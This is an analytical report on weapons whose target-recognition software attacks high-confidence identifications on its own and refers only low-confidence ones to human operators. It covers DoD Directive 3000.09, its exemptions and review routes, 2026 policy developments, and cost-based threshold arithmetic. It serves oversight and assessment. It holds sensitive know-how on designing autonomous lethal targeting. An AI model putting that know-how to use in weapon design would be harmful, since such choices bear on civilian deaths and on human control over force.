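# Referring only low-confidence target identifications to operators, and the requirement of human judgment over force

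## How target recognition produces a confidence score and which cases an operator sees

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that detects objects in sensor data, such as infrared or radar images, and labels them, for example as a type of vehicle. It gives each label a confidence score between 0 and 1, which is its estimate of how likely the label is to be correct. Designers can use these scores for selective referral, in which the system acts by itself on labels with high scores and refers those with low scores to a human operator. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of referral "deferral".

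US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under selective referral, people judge the uncertain cases, but nobody judges the others at the moment of attack. Whether that is enough is still debated. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported in December on the Pentagon's preparations for a command devoted to such weapons. Three months earlier, critics at a Washington hearing had warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can check it, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Loose vocabulary makes the debate harder, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need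 an Overhaul*, complained that there is no agreement even on what "autonomous weapons" means.

### From sensor data to a score

Ratches (2011), an Army Research Laboratory scientist, describes the usual sequence in *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks*. The software first removes noise from the image and steadies it, then marks regions that move or stand out from the background. It extracts features from each region and compares them with stored templates or models of targets. It then labels the object in increasingly specific terms, first as tracked or wheeled, then as a tank or truck, then as an M1 or T-72. Developers train the software on images of relevant scenes to set how it converts features into a confidence score. Newer systems can work without templates. *An Application-Agnostic Automatic Target Recognition System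 Using Vision Language Models* (2024) describes one that finds unexploded munitions on runways from descriptions in ordinary language.

*Definitions and Performance Measures*, a chapter in an engineering textbook, gives the example of software that declares an object to be a tank with a score of 0.8. This score can be read as a probability, within limits. The scores for all the available labels (say tank, truck and armoured personnel carrier) must add up to 1. They often depend on the assumptions that each label was equally likely before the image came in and that the training images resemble what the sensor captures in use. The 0.8 therefore rates "tank" only against the other labels on the list, in conditions like those of training. Only testing can establish whether labels with that score are right 80% of the time (calibration).

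Confidence scores also do not carry over from one detector to another. In *SAFARI* (2026), a project on autonomous inspection for hazards, the detector gave scores below 0.6 even to objects in plain view and good light, so the developers set the threshold for accepting a detection at 0.12. A requirement that a weapon act only on scores above 0.9 is therefore meaningless unless it specifies the detector.

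More important for an assessor, the score applies only to the label and does not measure whether an attack would be lawful. *Definitions and Performance Measures* defines "target" as engineers do, to mean any object of military interest, but the law of war uses the word far more narrowly. The chapter notes that a T-72 may belong to an enemy or to a NATO army, and that a military truck can have a civilian equivalent. Even a flawless recogniser could give a tank a score of 0.99 while its crew was surrendering, when attacking them would be unlawful.

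*Context Exploitation using Hierarchical Bayesian Models* (George, Banerjee and Moore, 2018) illustrates what an operator adds. The paper, funded by the US Missile Defense Agency, splits the path to an attack into four steps: obtain sensor readings, classify the object, determine whether the reading is reliable, and decide to fire or hold fire. Its example is a sensor that reports Russian bombers with 80% confidence, once over Kiev and once over New York. A sensible operator might raise the first figure to 90% and lower the second to 0.01%. For high scores, selective referral replaces this check with a comparison between the score and a threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, both reports would pass, and no operator would have the chance to reject the second. George and colleagues want to build context into the software, which would help, but their model covers only one kind of context, which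 is what objects tend to appear together.

### The threshold and the cases below it

The threshold is the score below which a case goes to an operator. There is usually a second cut-off near the bottom of the scale, below which the software drops the detection altogether. The textbook form of this three-way split is Chow's rule, after the engineer C. K. Chow, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes it out for a yes-or-no question. Let *p* be the probability that the object is a target, and *c* the cost of a referral on a scale where a mistake costs 1. Then:

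- if *p* > 1 − *c*, treat the object as a target;
- if *c* ≤ *p* ≤ 1 − *c*, refer it;
- if *p* < *c*, treat it as no target.

When *c* is 0.2, the system acts on identifications that score above 0.8, dismisses those below 0.2 and refers the rest to an operator. It treats scores of 0.88 and 0.96 the same way because both exceed 0.8.

The system also dismisses cases in the bottom band without anyone seeing them. This worries lawyers less because it mostly errs on the side of not shooting. But a dismissal can hide from the operator information relevant to another attack, such as a low-confidence detection of people beside a vehicle that scored high. An assessor should therefore want to know both the upper and lower cut-offs. The 0.12 in *SAFARI* is a lower cut-off, although its developers, like many engineers, call it a threshold.

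The share of cases that reaches the operator depends heavily on the upper threshold. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes software that sorts pictures of surface defects in factories and refers any picture with a score below 0.90, or with a gap of less than 0.10 between its two best labels. It handled 12% of the pictures by itself and referred 88%. Both of its mistakes were among the referred pictures, though two mistakes are too few to prove much. In *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?*, Sikar, Garcez and colleagues (2024) tested handwritten digits and small photographs. They set the threshold where they expected every accepted answer to be correct, and some correct answers were also referred to people. A factory can manage an 88% referral rate, but a crew with a minute to act may not be able to, and lowering the threshold is then the quickest way to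 reduce referrals.

### Four arrangements for one vehicle

People often confuse selective referral with three other ways of combining ATR and humans. Suppose an armed drone circles above a road, and its software labels a vehicle under some trees "armoured vehicle" with a score of 0.93. The threshold is 0.90.

Under selective referral, the system attacks at a score of 0.93 without an operator looking at the image first. If the branches had hidden more of the hull and the score had been 0.84, the system would have sent the image to an operator and the drone would have waited for an answer. If the vehicle scored at 0.93 is really a bulldozer, the system has made an unseen error, which is a wrong identification above the threshold. Even a skilled operator can't catch this error, because the system never refers the image.

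Under full approval, the drone cannot attack at 0.93 or at 0.84 until an operator approves. The score may still put the first vehicle at the head of the queue or highlight it on the display. A visitor to the control room could easily confuse this arrangement with one that refers only low-confidence identifications, since in both an operator approves or rejects scored images. When only low-confidence identifications are referred, however, the operator does not see the high-confidence ones.

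In a veto arrangement, the system notifies the operator that the drone is about to attack, and the operator has perhaps fifteen seconds to stop it. If the operator is busy with another vehicle or can't decide in time, the attack goes ahead as if they had approved it. Every engagement does at least appear on the operator's screen, whereas selective referral shows only those with low-confidence identifications.

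A decision-support tool is software that proposes targets to staff and is not part of a weapon system. The vehicle appears on a list at a headquarters, where staff decide whether to strike it and with what. Another unit may carry out the attack hours later. Such a tool can also filter by confidence score, but it shows staff only the high-scoring proposals, whereas selective referral sends operators the low-scoring identifications. The sentence "humans review the cases that the confidence score picks out" would be true of both.

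### When nobody answers

Referral takes time, which civilian uses can often spare. *Parking Space Ground Truth Test Automation by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a "low confidence switch" for labelling parking spaces. A label with 78% confidence stands if the threshold is below 78%; otherwise, a test engineer reviews it at some point before the analysis ends. A vehicle identified by a drone may be gone before an operator can review it. The designer therefore has to set a timeout default, which determines whether the system holds fire or fires when no operator answers in time.

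If the default when an operator doesn't answer is "hold fire", the system attacks in doubtful cases only with the operator's approval. If the default is "fire", the operator has only a veto over the lowest-scoring identifications still under consideration. The second arrangement seems to merit particular suspicion, because these cases were referred to a person for scoring too low to act on, and fifteen seconds without an answer does not raise the score.

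Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a system that cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended must either terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing. This clause does not mention unanswered referrals, but it supports the same conclusion because it does not allow the system to continue without that input.

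A case can also bypass the operator after it has been referred, because the sensor keeps collecting data while the operator decides. In *SAFARI*, repeated low-confidence sightings add up until the object is registered on the map as a hazard, which is a reasonable design for an inspection robot. A weapon that worked this way could refer the vehicle at 0.84, collect a few more frames, reach 0.91 and attack before the operator had replied. An assessor therefore has to ask whether a later score can override a referral.

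### Why militaries want it

Target recognition software is attractive mainly for its speed. Ratches judged in 2011 that people were still much better than software at telling targets from background, but could not get through the sensor data fast enough to engage effectively. Software that pointed out candidates to a human observer cut the time to find targets by roughly a factor of ten. He adds that a drone that recognises targets on board can send back only the parts of its video that matter, which reduces the load on its radio link. Soldier Systems reports that developers in the Army's work on small drones similarly want to reduce soldiers' fatigue and speed up decisions.

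Operators also have limited attention, and software that refers too many cases to them uses it up needlessly. Ratches notes that false alarms in ground combat can be so frequent that operators turn the recogniser off. In principle, if the software referred only the hard cases, a few operators could cover many sensors. This depends on the confidence scores being good enough to tell easy cases from hard ones.

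### Where the idea comes from, and what is known about fielded weapons

Selective referral draws on two lines of research. The older one is the reject option in pattern recognition, which lets a classifier give no answer. *Precision and Recall Reject Curves for Classification* (2023) credits Chow with introducing it and lists later names for it, including selective classification and abstention. Chow's first paper on the subject, published in 1957 and cited in *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025), dealt with machines that read printed characters. His analysis assumed that the probabilities were fully known, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that they are usually unknown in real problems.

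Researchers at the Air Force Institute of Technology applied the idea to weapons. Laine (2005), in *Optimization of Automatic Target Recognition with a Reject Option*, searched for the best thresholds for radar recognition given a limit on the share of cases the system may reject. Turnbaugh (2009), in *A Hybrid Template-Based Composite Classification System*, tested a similar option on radar data from a Florida air base. In this literature, a rejected case does not necessarily go to a person. Leap (2008), in *A Confidence Paradigm for Classification Systems*, explains that a "non-declaration" delays the label until the system has more evidence, which may come from another classifier. When a contractor writes that a system "defers" low-confidence identifications, the assessor therefore needs to find out who or what receives them.

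The second line is the military distinction between aided and automatic recognition. In aided recognition, the software marks up the image and a human observer makes the final decision; in automatic recognition, there is no observer. Aided recognition dominated for a long time. Ratches, Walters and colleagues (1997), in *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition*, reviewed ten years of Army research and found that most of it concerned aided recognition. Eckstein and Irvine (2001), in *Evaluating the benefits of assisted target recognition*, wrote that systems for analysing imagery generally require a human to validate the results. A decade later, Ratches still thought that full automation might prove unattainable, but he was judging the shape-matching software of his day, and that judgement is now dated. Selective referral is automatic above the confidence threshold and aided below it. Above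 the threshold, the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system becomes relevant. Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes the 2012 version, which describes a weapon that can "select and engage targets" without further human intervention.

Public accounts of weapons document both ends of this range. At the automatic end, Ratches gives the example of missile seekers that find their target in the last phase of flight. ATLAS, an Army targeting system for ground vehicles, is nearer the aided end. According to The National Interest's *The U.S. Army's Powerful Target Detection System Will Change Warfare*, its algorithm determines whether an object is a target, turns the weapon towards it and prepares the firing solution, with human decision-makers still involved. ATLAS counts as full approval if a soldier has to approve each shot, however much the machine has done beforehand.

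Neither example shows a weapon that acts on its own high-scoring identifications and refers only the rest to an operator. The Air Force dissertations do not either, since they are studies of classifiers, not of equipment in service. Secrecy limits what outsiders can infer from this lack of examples. Ratches wrote that nobody in an unclassified forum could give precise performance figures for the best systems. An assessor will have to use a programme's own test reports and operating settings to establish whether a weapon uses selective referral, and at what threshold.

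## Deciding which requirements of Directive 3000.09 apply

After establishing that a weapon uses selective referral, an assessor then determines which parts of Directive 3000.09 govern it. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January of that year. It sorts weapons by who selects the target, and a weapon's class determines who has to approve it. The White House ordered an update in June 2026, but searches in early December found no new text, so assessors still have to use the 2023 version.

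### The class of each arrangement

The glossary defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. An operator-supervised system is an autonomous system whose operators can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous system is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator and time the shot, as long as the operator keeps control over target selection.

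"Target selection" means identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets *for engagement*, so it goes further than recognition. ATR may label ten vehicles as tanks, but a person or the system must still select which ones to attack. Under selective referral, a score above the threshold is enough to select a target.

| Arrangement | Who selects the target | Class under the directive | Senior review |
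|---|---|---|---|
| Selective referral | The system above the threshold, an operator below it | Autonomous | Yes, unless exempt |
| Full approval | An operator | Semi-autonomous | No, if the weapon has no autonomous mode |
| Veto arrangement | The system | Autonomous (operator-supervised) | Yes, unless exempt |
| Decision-support tool | Staff | Outside the directive | No |

A weapon is autonomous even if it handles only a few cases alone. If it refers 99 vehicles to an operator and attacks the hundredth by itself, no operator selected the hundredth. The factory software that referred 88% of its pictures would also be autonomous if it were a weapon, because it decided the other 12% itself. Paragraph 1.2.c of the directive expressly requires senior approval for weapons that have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes.

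A weapon that refers doubtful identifications to operators counts as operator-supervised only if the operators can also monitor and stop the engagements it does not refer to them. Operators who see only the doubtful cases cannot stop any other attack. This is worth checking early, because two of the exemptions from senior review are open only to operator-supervised weapons.

Full approval is simple to classify in principle, but real weapons that use it can be harder to classify. A weapon whose threshold is so high that it refers every case to an operator works as full approval until somebody lowers the threshold. The glossary does not quite settle how to class such a weapon, because it defines an autonomous weapon by what it "can" do and a semi-autonomous weapon by what it "is intended" to do. Tan gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission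 alone. According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, however, an operator decides whether to attack each target. Tan concludes that a weapon's class depends on policy as well as technical capability.

The requirements that apply can therefore depend on a setting that a unit might change in a hurry. The directive partly addresses this by requiring combatant commanders, who run US operations in a region or a field of warfare, to ensure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exempt categories without specific approval. Suppose a unit short of time wants to lower the threshold on a weapon whose operator approves every attack, so that the weapon starts attacking by itself. The unit needs senior approval first, because the change would make the weapon autonomous. An assessor should check whether the software permits that change.

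The directive applies only to weapon systems, as defined in the Department's dictionary of military terms, so it does not cover decision-support tools. This exclusion is reasonable when staff choose targets from a tool's list and then assign a weapon. It is hard to defend when the list goes straight to a weapon without anyone choosing, because the tool then selects the targets. Tan expects more such cases, with autonomy located in a network of connected platforms rather than in any one weapon.

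### Whether approving a class and a threshold is selecting targets

A commander or contractor might reply that a human does select the targets. Before the mission, the commander approves an instruction to attack T-72 tanks identified with a confidence score above 0.9, in a certain valley, until four in the afternoon. On this view, the commander has selected every tank that fits the description, and the software only carries out the decision.

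The glossary rules this out. A specific target group has to be discrete, like a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flight of aircraft. Neither a general class of targets nor a specific type qualifies, and the glossary's example of a specific type is a particular model of tank. Adding a confidence threshold doesn't help, because it only sets how sure the software must be that a vehicle is a T-72, not which T-72s to attack.

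The limits on area and time are a stronger argument for classing the weapon as semi-autonomous, but the weapon differs from the "fire and forget" homing munitions that the directive puts in that class. Those munitions qualify when tactics and procedures make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only the targets an operator has selected. The operator selects the targets first, and the limits are meant to keep other objects out of the seeker's view. In the example, the commander has no particular tank in mind, and the weapon searches the valley and attacks any T-72s it finds.

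Suppose instead that the commander selects one formation that a reconnaissance aircraft has just found, and the weapon attacks the vehicles in it whose confidence scores are above 0.9. An operator has then selected every target as part of a specific group, and the threshold only determines which vehicles in that group the weapon attacks. On a plain reading, the weapon is then semi-autonomous, even though the software also refers doubtful cases to an operator.

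Tan uses a similar case to show where the definition is unclear. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance found twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. Tan thinks that letting the drones hunt the tanks one by one would arguably break the chain of human judgment, and wants the Pentagon to explain how tightly bounded a group must be. Confidence scores make the problem worse. A tank that scores 0.95 for "T-72" may not be one the commander chose, because a T-72 from another unit would score just as high. A programme that relies on group selection should be able to show how the weapon recognises the group and what it does when the group breaks up.

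The commander's approval is relevant to a separate requirement, appropriate human judgment, which the directive applies to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Choosing the type of target, the area, the hours and the confidence threshold involves judgment, and the directive has reviewers consider how attacks are planned as well as how they are carried out. The United States has argued in the UN talks that people can exercise judgment through automation. The commander's approval can therefore help show that a selective-referral weapon meets the requirement, but it cannot change the weapon's classification as autonomous.

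### When an engagement goes outside its limits

Paragraph 1.2.a.(1)(b) is the part of the directive closest to referral. It requires testing, training and doctrine to give sufficient confidence that a weapon unable to stay within its intended limits will either end the engagement or request operator input.

Selective referral can supply both. Suppose the armed drone above the road has begun attacking a vehicle that scored 0.93, and the score drops to 0.84 as the vehicle moves under thicker branches. A well-designed system would break off and ask the operator, and would hold fire if no answer came. The paragraph does not mention confidence, so a low score triggers it only if the programme has made a minimum score one of the constraints on an engagement. The assessor needs to find that constraint in the programme's documents.

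Referring only low-scoring identifications to operators also leaves much of the paragraph uncovered. A vehicle that scores 0.97 may drive out of the approved area, or the approved hour may end while the drone is still circling. In either case the score stays high, so the case never reaches an operator. The weapon needs separate checks on place and time that override the score.

A confident error does not trigger the paragraph's duty to end the engagement or obtain input, because the system must first detect that something has gone wrong. If the vehicle that scored 0.93 is a bulldozer, the label, the area and the time all still pass the software's checks, so it does not stop or request input. The commander did not intend to attack a bulldozer, and the glossary calls the result an "unintended engagement".

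Protection against unseen errors has to come from other requirements. The same part of the directive requires weapons to work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and to be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. The glossary's causes of failure include decoys, spoofing and unanticipated battlefield situations, all of which could produce a confident error. But the glossary defines "minimising" as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, not as reaching the lowest possible risk.

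The directive gives no figure for "acceptable", but it assigns the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomy in weapons. These would be limits on a weapon's performance, such as a maximum rate of wrong attacks, rather than confidence thresholds. An assessor can reasonably ask which limits applied to the programme. They can also ask whether testers counted errors above the confidence threshold separately, since a low overall error rate could hide a high rate among the identifications that no operator reviews.

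### The route to approval

An autonomous weapon that is not exempt needs senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. Formal development begins at the acquisition stage called Milestone B for major programmes, and after the preliminary design review for others. The Under Secretaries for Policy and for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. For the fielding decision, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Fielding includes putting a prototype into operational use, so a programme can't avoid the second review by calling its weapon a demonstrator.

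Paragraph 4.1.c lists what the reviewers must verify before development. Selective referral raises particular questions under several of the headings:

1. The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment in the way the military plans to use the weapon. Reviewers would need to know who sets the threshold, and what that person knows about the errors above it.
2. The design follows the rule in paragraph 1.2.a.(1)(b) on engagements that go outside their limits. The timeout default belongs here. If the system refers a case because it has reached one of those limits, firing without an answer would breach this requirement.
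3. The design and the plan for using it account for risks to non-targets. The directive mentions "target selection and engagement logic" as an example of what to examine, and in this arrangement the threshold is a central part of that logic.
4. Safety features, protection against tampering and cybersecurity address and minimise failures. They should cover the threshold setting itself.
5. Test plans cover realistic conditions and enemy action, to a standard that reflects how serious an unintended engagement would be.
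6. Plans exist to keep any AI consistent with the Department's ethical principles for AI and its strategy for responsible AI.
7. Lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

The review before fielding, under paragraph 4.1.d, has similar requirements to the earlier review but generally requires results where the earlier one accepted plans. The programme must have demonstrated that the weapon's capabilities, displays, training and doctrine allow appropriate human judgment and use in accordance with the law of war. It must also have a system for monitoring changes in the environment, the input data and the way units use the weapon. This monitoring matters a great deal for selective referral, because confidence scores depend on how closely new images resemble the training images. Testers must also have shown that programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly, and lawyers must have finished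 their review.

Operators must also be able to readily understand the display. Paragraph 1.2.a.(3) gives the example of clearly indicating which actions operators need to perform and which the system will perform. An operator who sees a steady stream of referred vehicles could easily assume that every attack appears on the screen. If trained operators believe this, the weapon has a problem under the directive even when its recognition software works well.

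The sixth item on both lists may be weak in practice. In October, a congressional watchdog found that Pentagon weapons and projects with AI did not always closely follow the Department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects it surveyed included target recognition. An assessor should therefore ask for the evidence behind any claim that a programme follows the principles.

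Approval covers only the weapon that the reviewers considered. A modified version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that it falls outside the original approval. The directive does not mention confidence thresholds here. It seems better to treat the rule for attacking as part of the algorithm, because lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.75 allows the system to attack vehicles that it would previously have sent to an operator. One could also argue that this change leaves the algorithm untouched, since the software computes the same scores as before.

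The assessor may not need to settle that argument. Combatant commanders must use weapons consistently with their design, testing and approval, and tests at a threshold of 0.90 provide little assurance about attacks at 0.75. It is safest for the approval to state the permitted range of thresholds and who may change the threshold within that range. Otherwise, a unit with more referrals than it can handle could lower the threshold and believe it was still using the approved weapon.

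### Exemptions and the urgent-need waiver

Paragraph 1.2.d exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review if they have no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously. It also exempts autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel (equipment, not people).

The two exemptions most relevant to selective referral concern defence against materiel targets. One covers operator-supervised weapons that protect installations with personnel, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people on board, against time-critical or saturation attacks. Time-critical attacks leave very little time to respond, and saturation attacks involve more incoming weapons than the defenders can deal with one at a time. The other exemption is similar and covers the defence of remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels.

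A gun that protects a base from swarms of drones could therefore use selective referral without senior review, provided that its operators can also stop it from firing on high-scoring objects. The armed drone above the road would need senior review because it searches for vehicles to attack rather than intercepting an attack, and vehicles usually have people in them. Programmes cannot assume that they are exempt, since the directive calls for a documented determination before development and again before fielding, which an assessor can ask to see.

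These exemptions are the main way the directive allows for a shortage of time. An exempt weapon skips the review by senior officials, but it must still go through ordinary acquisition approval, testing and legal review, and allow appropriate levels of human judgment.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four senior officials involved in the reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive them. Paragraph 4.2 limits the waiver to the review requirements in section 4 and paragraph 1.2.c. The requirement of human judgment in paragraph 1.2.a still applies, as does the military departments' separate duty to carry out legal reviews. But senior officials no longer check that the programme has met these requirements, so whoever next assesses a waived weapon should examine it more closely. An assessor who comes across a waiver should also consult the "Autonomous Weapons Waiver Policy",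 which the Institute for Law & AI lists among the notable provisions of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026.

### What the directive leaves open

The directive does not require a human in the loop or ban selective referral. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 update, said when the Pentagon released it that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). A later Breaking Defense article found no major new limits on autonomous weapons and described the new flow chart and working group as ways to help officials through the process.

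Officials sometimes describe Directive 3000.09 as stricter than its text. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive contains no such rule, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that attacks without further operator input. An assessor who took the official's statement as the standard would reject weapons that the directive allows. Tan also reads the directive more strictly than it is worded. He takes it to mean that the US military does not currently authorise the deployment of offensive, fully autonomous weapons, though he notes that the Department has not directly said so. Under the text, senior reviewers decide whether to authorise them.

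The directive also does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment". It sets no minimum confidence score, no share of cases that operators must see and no minimum time for a decision. According to Tan, the United States said in 2016 that it had left the standard vague on purpose, because the right level of judgment depends on the setting. An assessor therefore cannot establish compliance or a breach from the confidence threshold alone, whether it is 0.95 or 0.80. The same threshold might be acceptable against incoming missiles at sea but unacceptable against vehicles on a road with civilian traffic. The assessor has to judge the threshold together with the place, the targets, the test results and the time operators have.

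### Changes ordered and proposed in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. Three months after the deadline, searches find neither an updated text nor an announcement of one. Vincent's 2 December article on plans for the Autonomous Warfare Command does not mention a revised directive either. The Pentagon may have issued one without publishing it. An assessor with access should ask the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, which receives requests for senior review under the 2023 text.

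The memorandum does not specify how the definitions or the human-judgment requirement should change, and its general policy could support making them looser or stricter. It calls for faster adoption of AI and for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which might mean fewer or quicker reviews. It also calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A selective-referral weapon that did not show operators any identifications above the confidence threshold would fit that definition poorly. But corrective action can come after an attack, so a weapon could be controllable in this sense without giving operators a chance to prevent one.

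The order followed a public dispute over autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Pentagon took coercive action in February and March against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* noted that the Pentagon was not publicly known to use any frontier AI model in such weapons.

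A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rushed update. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that allied countries might then restrict US access to bases and airspace. Adversaries would have a motive to cause such incidents by manipulating hastily fielded weapons. This worry applies to selective referral because an enemy who can make the software confident in a wrong identification also prevents it from being referred to an operator.

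The letter contained six questions for Hegseth and a request for answers by 26 June. One was how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by recommendations from decision-support tools, which the 2023 text does not cover. Gallego had received no reply when NOTUS spoke to him the following week. Horowitz, who had left the Pentagon by then, was less worried about the update because he trusted the military to put reliability first. He thought Congress should use the occasion to write the human role in decisions about force into law.

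In an article published in July, during the 90 days, Tan argued for clarifying the three classes of weapon rather than replacing them. Above all, he wanted to define the limits of a specific target group and explain which class covers newer AI systems that plan and carry out several steps. Defining those limits would help an assessor most, because without them a programme can describe a search for a type of vehicle as an attack on a group, and so claim to need no senior review.

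The Senate Armed Services Committee has gone further than the White House in spelling out what human judgment involves. Its draft of the defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027, finished on 10 June, would put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported that the bill would essentially ban using AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force without such judgment. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. It also includes substantial portions of a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, which Kelly introduced in the Senate as the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*.

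The committee's text would require weapons to let human operators supervise them and intervene or end an engagement. Weapons would also have to include fail-safe mechanisms for returning to manual control and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The bill would also write the existing review process into law and set up a repository of failures and near misses. It would not ban selective referral, and it urges the Department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

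The duties to allow supervision and intervention would probably matter most for a selective-referral weapon. The 2023 directive permits autonomous weapons that operators do not supervise if senior officials approve them. The Senate text would apparently require some way to follow and stop attacks above the threshold, which would make selective referral more like a veto arrangement. The record-keeping duty would help with unseen errors because investigators could compare the score and threshold behind each attack with what the weapon hit. However, as NOTUS pointed out, the bill does not explain what appropriate human judgment would look like.

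None of this is binding yet. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate on 15 June (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Bill 4784*, 2026). The House passed its own version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). Searches in early December found no record that the Senate had passed its bill or that the two chambers had agreed on a final text.

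## Setting the threshold from the cost of errors and the time operators have

Directive 3000.09 sets no minimum confidence score, so each programme has to choose a threshold and be able to justify it. The usual method weighs the harm of a wrong engagement against the burden of asking an operator. However, a threshold chosen this way may send operators more cases than they have time to review.

In an invented example, ATR labels 1,000 objects as targets during one operation. It gives 700 of them a score of 0.98, 200 a score of 0.90 and 100 a score of 0.70. The scores are calibrated, so 14 of the labels at 0.98 are wrong, 20 of those at 0.90 and 30 of those at 0.70. A real system's scores may be less accurate, which would change every figure below.

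### The price a threshold puts on an error

Let *p* be the score, *L* the cost of a wrong engagement and *r* the cost of a referral. If the weapon attacks without referring the case, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *L*. If it refers the case to an operator who is always right, the cost is *r*. The system should therefore refer a case when (1 − *p*) × *L* is greater than *r*. Dividing by *L* and writing *c* for *r*/*L* gives *p* < 1 − *c*, so the threshold is *t* = 1 − *c*, the upper cut-off in Chow's rule.

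If a wrong engagement costs 20 times as much as a referral, *c* is 1/20 and the threshold is 0.95. The system then refers 300 objects and leaves 14 errors that no operator sees. If a wrong engagement costs 100 times as much, *c* is 1/100 and the threshold is 0.99. No object in the example scores that high, so every object goes to an operator, as under full approval. The table shows the total cost, measured in referrals.

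| Threshold | Cases referred | Unseen errors | Total cost if an error equals 20 referrals | Total cost if an error equals 100 referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 100 | 34 | 780 | 3,500 |
| 0.95 | 300 | 14 | 580 | 1,700 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

An assessor can also work backwards from a threshold to see how bad it implies a wrong engagement is. With perfect operators, a threshold of 0.95 implies that a wrong engagement is no worse than 20 referrals. At two minutes per referral, that is 40 minutes of an operator's time, and few commanders would agree that mistakenly destroying a bus is no worse than losing 40 minutes. Saving operators' time therefore can't justify such a threshold alone, and the justification has to come from the risk that the target may escape or shoot first while the weapon waits.

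Suppose one referral in ten loses a real target, and the programme counts a lost target as half as bad as a wrong engagement. Then *c* is 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05, and the threshold is again 0.95. An assessor can test and dispute those two figures more easily than a threshold given without them.

The costs of errors and referrals also differ from case to case, and a single threshold for the whole operation doesn't account for this. The delay from referral matters more for a tank about to enter a tunnel than for one parked in a field, and an error does more harm beside a market than in empty desert. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes Chow's rule with a referral cost that depends on the individual case.

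The cautious threshold that Sikar and colleagues used does not depend on how much harm an error does or how much operator time a referral takes, so it gives a commander no reason to think that the operators can handle the referrals.

### Operators who make mistakes

Let *e* be the chance that an operator decides a referred case wrongly. A referral then costs *r* plus *e* × *L*, and the same comparison gives a threshold of *t* = 1 − *c* − *e*. With *c* at 0.05 and *e* at 0.10, the threshold drops from 0.95 to 0.85, and the 200 objects that score 0.90 no longer go to an operator. Referring them would not reduce the number of mistakes, because the software and the operators would each get 20 wrong.

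Under this formula, the worse the operators are, the more the weapon does by itself. A contractor could therefore defend a low threshold by citing poor operators, when better training or images might be the right remedy. The formula also gives human judgment no value beyond its accuracy, but Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate levels of human judgment whether or not they lower the error rate.

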